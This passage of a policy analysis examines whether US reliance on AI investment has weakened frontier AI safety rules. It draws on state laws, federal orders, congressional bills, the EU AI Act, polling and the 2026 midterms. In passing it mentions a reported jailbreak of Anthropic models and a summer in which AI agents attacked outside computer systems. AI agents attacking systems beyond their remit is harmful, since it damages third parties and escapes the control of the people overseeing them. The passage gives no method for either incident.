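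The order's exceptions are harder to reconcile with a fear of losing investment. It told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI rules, but the draft could not override state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state that bans data centers, as New York's governor did when she halted new ones in 2026, threatens AI capital spending far more directly than a state that asks developers to publish safety plans. An administration worried mainly about construction would have tried to override data center laws first. Local opposition to data centers may have made that politically impossible, but a dislike of rules about models still explains the order better than a fear for GDP does.

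It did not stop states from legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, and Illinois followed in 2026. The administration sent Congress a preemption framework in March 2026, but it had not become law when CPO Magazine covered the June order.

### The state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure and incident reporting. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two newer measures that go slightly further. Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin designating and overseeing organizations that verify AI risks.

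Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York both rejected stricter AI rules than the ones they signed. In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. When he signed SB 53 a year later, he said the state could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

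Each state dropped the provision that could have kept a finished model off the market and kept only provisions that cost the companies little. Lindblom and Block would both have expected this. Heavy lobbying would produce the same result, so the two governors' decisions don't show which explanation is right.

### California's budget and its safety law

California is probably the best place to look for the effects of dependence, because its budget relies on AI share prices in a way officials can measure. The richest 1 percent of Californians pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Much of their income comes from selling shares or being paid in them.

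California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, has tracked income tax revenue from technology companies' share-based pay since 2023 in its posts on *California Economy and Taxes*. It estimated that such pay at large companies, including Nvidia, Google and Meta, accounted for about 6 percent of the state's income tax withholding in the years before 2023 and about 10 percent in the first half of 2024. CalMatters (2026) reported that the share was again about 10 percent in 2025. These figures exclude taxes on investors' gains.

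In November 2025, two months after Newsom signed SB 53, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025) described income tax as California's "lone bright spot". The state had added no payroll jobs so far that year and taxable sales were flat, but income tax collections were growing at double-digit rates because of enthusiasm about AI. The report raised the revenue estimate for three budget years by $11.1 billion. Formulas in the state constitution sent $7 billion of that to schools and community colleges and $3.4 billion to reserves and debt payments, so politicians had little new money to spend as they liked. A fall in revenue would quickly reduce school funding, however, because the same formulas cut it by about 40 cents for each dollar lost.

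California's reliance on the boom deepened in 2026. The office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) shows income tax revenue rising 16 percent, from $131.3 billion in the 2024–25 fiscal year to $152.4 billion in 2025–26. Past major stock market crashes reduced the state's income tax revenue by 30 percent for three years. A fall of that size from the 2025–26 level would cost about $46 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the state's general revenue.

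By November 2026 the office thought the boom was probably a speculative bubble. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) projected a deficit of $2 billion for 2027–28 under the office's main forecast, but deficits above $30 billion a year if shares crashed during 2027. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) put that deficit at $35 billion by 2028–29. The office recommended building reserves, repaying debts and finding lasting budget solutions.

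California, one of the governments with the most to lose from a fall in AI shares, was the first in the country to pass a frontier safety law, and it later added to that law as its dependence grew. The state probably knew about the risk, since the Legislative Analyst's Office had been publishing its estimates for two years before Governor Newsom signed the law. His administration's January 2026 budget counted on the boom continuing. It projected a deficit of about $3 billion, compared with the office's $18 billion, mainly because it left out the risk of a market downturn (Legislative Analyst's Office, *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026)).

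But California's example is strong evidence only about light rules. A duty to publish a safety plan gives investors little reason to sell Nvidia, and the office found that small, short-lived market falls usually do little lasting damage to tax revenue. Newsom did oppose a proposed tax on billionaires, which threatened revenue more directly because they could leave the state and take their income tax payments with them. A developer can't escape SB 53 by moving to Texas. California's leaders therefore seem to have been sensitive to losing revenue, which a disclosure law wouldn't cause.

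### Federal review of new models

Federal policy also tightened in 2026, although Trump had spent the previous year removing AI rules. On June 2 he signed an order similar to the draft he had called off on May 21. He had worried that the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, he asked developers to let federal agencies examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely.

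The review is voluntary, and an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or any other permit requirement for new models. But Mondaq warned that developers might find the review close to compulsory, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the Treasury leads much of the work with the defense and homeland security departments. The Treasury is responsible for financial stability, so its role fits the idea that economic dependence can be a reason for supervision.

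Later that month, the Commerce Department imposed the harshest American restriction on a frontier developer. It used export controls, which govern what Americans may send or show to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Quartz, the department acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The White House also pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

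None of this fits a government afraid to interrupt AI companies. The directive temporarily kept two of the country's best models from paying customers, which no state safety law had done. *Trump tells Axios he no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* (Jones, 2026) reports that Trump did not rule out emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry.

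The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Trump said of AI that "the good far outweighs the bad". He also had a quarrel with Anthropic that was unrelated to safety. The Pentagon had put the company on a supply-chain risk list when talks over a military contract collapsed. The episode shows that officials would accept a short interruption at one company. They never tried a cap on every developer, which would have been a much larger economic risk.

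After the alarm of September 2026, the White House again chose a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). At the same event, Trump backed building more data centers (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

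In early December the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still called the accord nonbinding. One account, AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), suggests that the administration had gone further. It describes mandatory incident reporting from October 9, with unclear penalties, but it is a machine-written news summary and so is weak evidence for such an important change.

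Informal control appeals to a president who worries about the markets because he can relax it in a day. It also gives him more personal power than a law would. In November the Associated Press found that the White House had asked staff at the federal AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). This arrangement nearly fits Block's expectation that officials would prefer concessions that add to their own power.

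### The bills in Congress

Congress moved towards stricter proposals in 2026 but passed none. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. The block applied to state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the draft's model testing program was voluntary. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

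The two sponsors turned the frontier portion into the FRONTIER Act in July. It applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

By early December there were three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think it would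 formalize what the Trump administration was already doing, so the voluntary review may have been stricter in practice than the June order suggests.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest and is the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop a model, such as computing power. Such limits could directly reduce demand for chips.

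Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most duties would apply to developers from mid-2028, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. A long delay gives companies time to adjust their contracts, but Przeworski and Wallerstein's model implies that fear of the coming rule could reduce investment in the meantime.

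The lack of a federal AI law does not prove the constraint claim, because Congress has a long record of not regulating technology. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it never dealt with the problems of data brokers, search engines, app stores and social media, the markets on which AI is now built. By December 2025 the only enacted measure in the law firm Steptoe's AI legislative tracker (2025) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent. Two children's online safety bills were stuck in disputes over preemption and enforcement, according to Tech Policy Press. Congress could not agree even on these bills, which pose no obvious threat to GDP, so it would probably have struggled to regulate frontier AI whatever the state of the economy.

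### Europe, with less AI investment to lose

The European Union depends far less on AI capital spending than the United States does. If such dependence constrains safety regulation, the EU should have stricter rules, and it does. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

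Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €100 billion in revenue could be fined up to €3 billion. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The EU also postponed parts of its AI Act. In July 2025 the European Commission refused dozens of companies' requests for a pause, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It said the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

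Worries about growth can weaken AI rules even where there is no boom to protect. Unlike American officials, who feared losing the boom they had, Europe feared missing out on AI. The European Commission's proposal delayed rules that affect many European businesses but left in place the safety duties on the most capable models, which fall mostly on American companies. Governments seem to find it easier to regulate an industry when the costs fall abroad, which supports a weak version of the claim that economic dependence on AI constrains safety regulation.

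Still, the safety duties passed in Europe and in American states are quite similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California, New York and the EU all adopted this requirement even though they depend on AI investment to very different degrees, so dependence can't have much influence on whether a government adopts it.

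### Which explanation fits the timing

The administration's opposition to AI regulation, shown by Trump's revocation of Biden's order, predates the claim that AI was carrying the economy. Even the AI Action Plan of July 2025, one of the steps that followed the revocation (Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*, 2025), came out a week before Renaissance Macro's estimate. Ideology explains this early opposition well, but it would not have predicted Trump's introduction of federal review in 2026. The June 2026 order was the first of his orders to give the government a role in assessing advanced models, whereas the earlier ones dealt mainly with deregulation and state laws (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

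Federal testing of AI models never stopped, so the policy change was smaller than it looks. The voluntary agreements for testing models before release began under the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Trump's officials kept the system and concentrated on security risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

Some decisions closely match what a government worried about competition with China would do. It would try to keep foreigners from using the best American models, as the Commerce Department did in June, and it would resist a slowdown that only Americans observed. But Trump said in June that the United States was "beating China by a lot". A country that far ahead could spend a few weeks testing models and keep its lead, and concern about China gives no reason to oppose a safety law that applies equally to Chinese models sold in America.

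Federalism explains why the moratorium was defeated, why preemption failed in December 2025, and why the first laws came from states. It doesn't explain why Congress passed no safety law of its own. States were less timid than Hacker and Pierson's argument would suggest, at least about disclosure laws that a developer can't avoid by moving.

Lobbying best explains changes that happened too fast for economic data to have caused them. American growth did not change much around May 21, when Trump dropped the testing order after hearing from Sacks and Zuckerberg, or in the 12 days before he signed a similar one. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Zuckerberg also told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, after the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft had praised a proposal for an industry body to police AI. Lobbying can also push towards restriction. Amazon,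 whose report led to the limits on Anthropic's models, partly owned Anthropic and competed with it.

Policy tightened mainly when AI appeared to become more dangerous. A security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine thought that Anthropic's Mythos model had accelerated the return to reviewing models before release. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. On September 10, before Amodei's essay and the fall in chip shares, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill on September 15, the day after chip shares fell. They showed no sign that the market's reaction had frightened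 them. Their leaders didn't schedule a vote, but bills had been stalling in Congress before the shares fell.

The stricter December bills followed both an election and these incidents, so the danger may not have been their only cause. Public pressure could have made politicians respond to incidents they would otherwise have ignored.

Economic growth does not explain the timing of Trump's AI policies well. He issued his order against state laws in December 2025, in a quarter when the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2 percent, and signed the safety accord at the end of a quarter of 4.3 percent growth. He could not have known the weak figure when he signed the order, because the latest published data then showed growth of 3.8 percent. The timing is therefore only weak support for Vogel's theory that business has more power when people worry about the economy. AI capital spending also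 kept climbing through 2026 while federal scrutiny of AI developers increased.

Growth fears more plausibly explain the form that scrutiny took. The administration cut the review period, ruled out licensing and chose an accord without penalties. Those choices fit the private worry about markets that insiders described in September, but they fit Trump's dislike of regulation equally well. Congress and the White House never had to decide on a binding limit on training while AI shares were falling. Such a decision would be the hardest test of the claim that economic dependence on AI spending constrains safety regulation.

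## What polls and elections show about voters' priorities

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI safety rules even if the rules slow AI down, but very few name AI as the issue that decides their vote. The growth argument assumes voters would punish officials more for losing AI-led growth than for leaving AI unregulated. Polls and the November 2026 midterm elections suggest that AI-led growth wins officials little support, but they are much weaker evidence of how voters would react to a recession they blamed on a safety rule.

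### Safety rules or faster AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, less than two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. Respondents could say this without accepting any tradeoff, so questions that ask what they would give up for caution are more useful.

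Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86 percent of adults nationwide supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

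Gallup found almost the same split in 2025 when it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower progress. Other pollsters asked about losing ground to China instead. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which voters chose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a similar question from the polling firm Change Research.

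| Poll | Who answered | Price of caution | For rules or caution | For speed or against rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Less chance of staying ahead of China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Possible loss of the US lead over China | Majority | Minority |
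| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |

None of these questions mentions lost growth, jobs or savings, so they don't test the growth argument's trade-off between safety rules and the economy. The majority who already think AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as a loss. A downturn that took half a percent off GDP would cost about $150 billion a year, or roughly $1,150 per household. Support for safety rules would probably be lower if a question included that figure.

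The AP-NORC poll comes closest to comparing the public's concerns about AI with its desire for economic growth. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. A smaller majority gave that rating to growing the economy. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the reason officials most often cited for resisting AI rules. However, respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

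### How wording changes the answer

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults held that view in February 2026, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. But Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, and only 21 percent said the pace was about right or too slow, compared with 35 percent in the AP-NORC poll. People without a firm view seem to choose those answers when they can't say they are unsure. Other polls differ more. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey in which only half of voters said AI was moving too fast, while Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll.

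The middle option a poll offers also affects its results. In June 2026 Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent felt both equally. The same month, a survey for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and offered "neutral" instead of "equally". Only 19 percent were neutral, and 18 percent were more excited, twice Pew's share.

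In the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, support for banning local data centers depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When it was allowing them with safety requirements and job protections, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent chose to allow them. A politician could cite either result as evidence of what voters want.

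Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. It was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The AI Policy Institute got higher figures, such as 86 percent for a guaranteed off switch, by asking people whether they agreed with a statement. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so those figures are probably too high. The institute also recruited respondents from opt-in web panels, which represent the public less reliably than the randomly selected panel used for the AP-NORC poll.

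Question wording changes the size of the majority for AI regulation but rarely removes it. Pollsters get similar results when they simply ask how much regulation people want. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens, 65 percent thought the government had done too little.

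### Why concern seldom decides a vote

Voters can want AI regulated without basing their vote on it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when an October *New York Times*/Siena poll asked voters an open-ended question about the most important issue for their vote, less than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers. The economy came first, with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as the country's most important problem.

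A small group of voters can matter in a close race. If 1 percent of voters choose a candidate based on AI alone, and four-fifths of them back the one who wants stricter rules, that candidate gains 0.8 points and the opponent 0.2, a net advantage of 0.6 points. Few races are that close, but candidates in those races would have good reason to care about these voters.

In an NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The exit poll named the issue and let voters rate it alongside others, while the *Times* poll made them pick one. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it counted a voter angry about an electricity bill the same as one worried about biological weapons.

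Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Someone who wants safety rules but expects neither party to pass them may have little reason to vote on that issue.

### Why AI-led growth earns little credit

Niquette and Cook (2025) describe the AI boom as a political liability in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried*, which Bloomberg published the day after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. They write that the administration wanted AI companies to keep expanding because they were powering the economy and the stock market, but that voters objected to the effect of data centers on their electricity bills. That complaint had helped Democrats win the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey a month earlier.

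One example is Lordstown, an Ohio village in a region that had lost 40 percent of its manufacturing jobs in two decades. A developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion data center there, which would employ about 1,600 people at the peak of construction but only 120 permanently, or one for every $30 million invested. The permanent jobs would pay more than $84 an hour on average, and the developer offered $10.8 million for water infrastructure. The village council still tried to block large data centers, and the mayor said the issue had decided four council elections.

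National growth from AI is similarly hard for politicians to claim credit for, because many voters fear what AI will do to the economy. Most of the stock market gains went to the richest tenth of households, and the economy added only 156,000 jobs in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of respondents in the May Economist/YouGov poll doubted that AI's economic gains would be widely shared. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, as did most of the 2,064 adults in a May survey by CBS News (2026). YouGov (2026) reported that more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it.

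Gene Sperling, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that Republicans could repeat a Democratic mistake. Biden and Kamala Harris had campaigned on big investments in electric cars and clean energy, but voters cared more about the cost of living. In line with that warning, Trump's party lost the midterms badly even though the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the quarter before the election. AI doesn't explain the defeat, since inflation was 3.8 percent and Trump was unpopular for many reasons.

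Officials still can't ignore a downturn, because voters who lose their jobs may punish the president even if they gave the president no credit for growth that went mostly to shareholders.

### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, tested AI as a campaign issue. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6. Groups that oppose strict rules spent $27.9 million of that, and pro-safety groups and critics of the industry spent $44.4 million.

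AI companies and their investors supplied much of the money on both sides. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to the Leading the Future network, which supports a single federal law that would override state rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave the network another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which supports binding rules for frontier developers.

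| Network | Position | General election results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light federal rules that override state laws | Lost three competitive races, all with Republican candidates; won safe seats and one Florida race |
| Public First | Binding rules on frontier developers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Less political power for AI companies | All ten candidates they opposed lost, nine of them Republicans |

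Gage credits the last two groups with 11 defeats, but these involved only ten candidates because both groups opposed Jon Husted in the Ohio Senate race. Husted and the other Republicans ran in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing.

Party seems to have mattered far more than AI policy. Public First backed candidates from both parties for the same reason, yet its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it supported Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. The main exception is Jimmy Gomez of California, a Democrat who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support, though in a heavily Democratic district.

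*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim 2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, reads the result as a vote for guardrails (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*), though she has an obvious interest in that reading. The pattern of wins by party fits Hashim's conclusion better.

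Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Much of this campaigning concerned tax breaks and electricity, though in an unusual Montana advertisement the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction.

Voters were much clearer about data centers, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of planned American data center capacity. These voters were willing to turn away AI investment, which makes it hard to claim that the public will always protect it. But each town was giving up only a tiny part of national growth, and the measures came from places where opposition was strong enough to force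 a vote.

### Incentives in 2027

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Hashim expects a strong frontier AI law to pass within a few months. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members.

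Republicans have less to fear from supporting an AI testing law than they did in 2025. Most Republican voters want more regulation, and the industry's main political network has just lost its competitive races. But the network still has more than $20 million and plans to spend in 2028, when its money may have more influence in primaries that few people follow closely.

The pressure on Democrats to act on AI may not produce safety rules. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that new AI policies will have to change how voters feel in their daily lives by 2028, and that this pressure is likely to divide the party. Schneier and Sanders (2026) complain in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* that Democrats had no compelling AI plan, and propose starting with data centers. Voters notice electricity bills more readily than prevented accidents, so Congress could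 restrict data center construction, which would directly reduce AI capital spending but do little about dangerous models.

Voters usually hold the president's party responsible for the economy, so Trump has more reason than congressional Democrats to fear a fall in AI spending. Democrats would share more of the blame if they forced a strict law past him, particularly if growth then slowed in 2027, as Goldman's economists expected. Disclosure and testing rules carry little of this risk because they cost little. A cap on training is riskier. More than three-quarters of adults in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, but they were polled while the economy was growing and might answer differently in a downturn.
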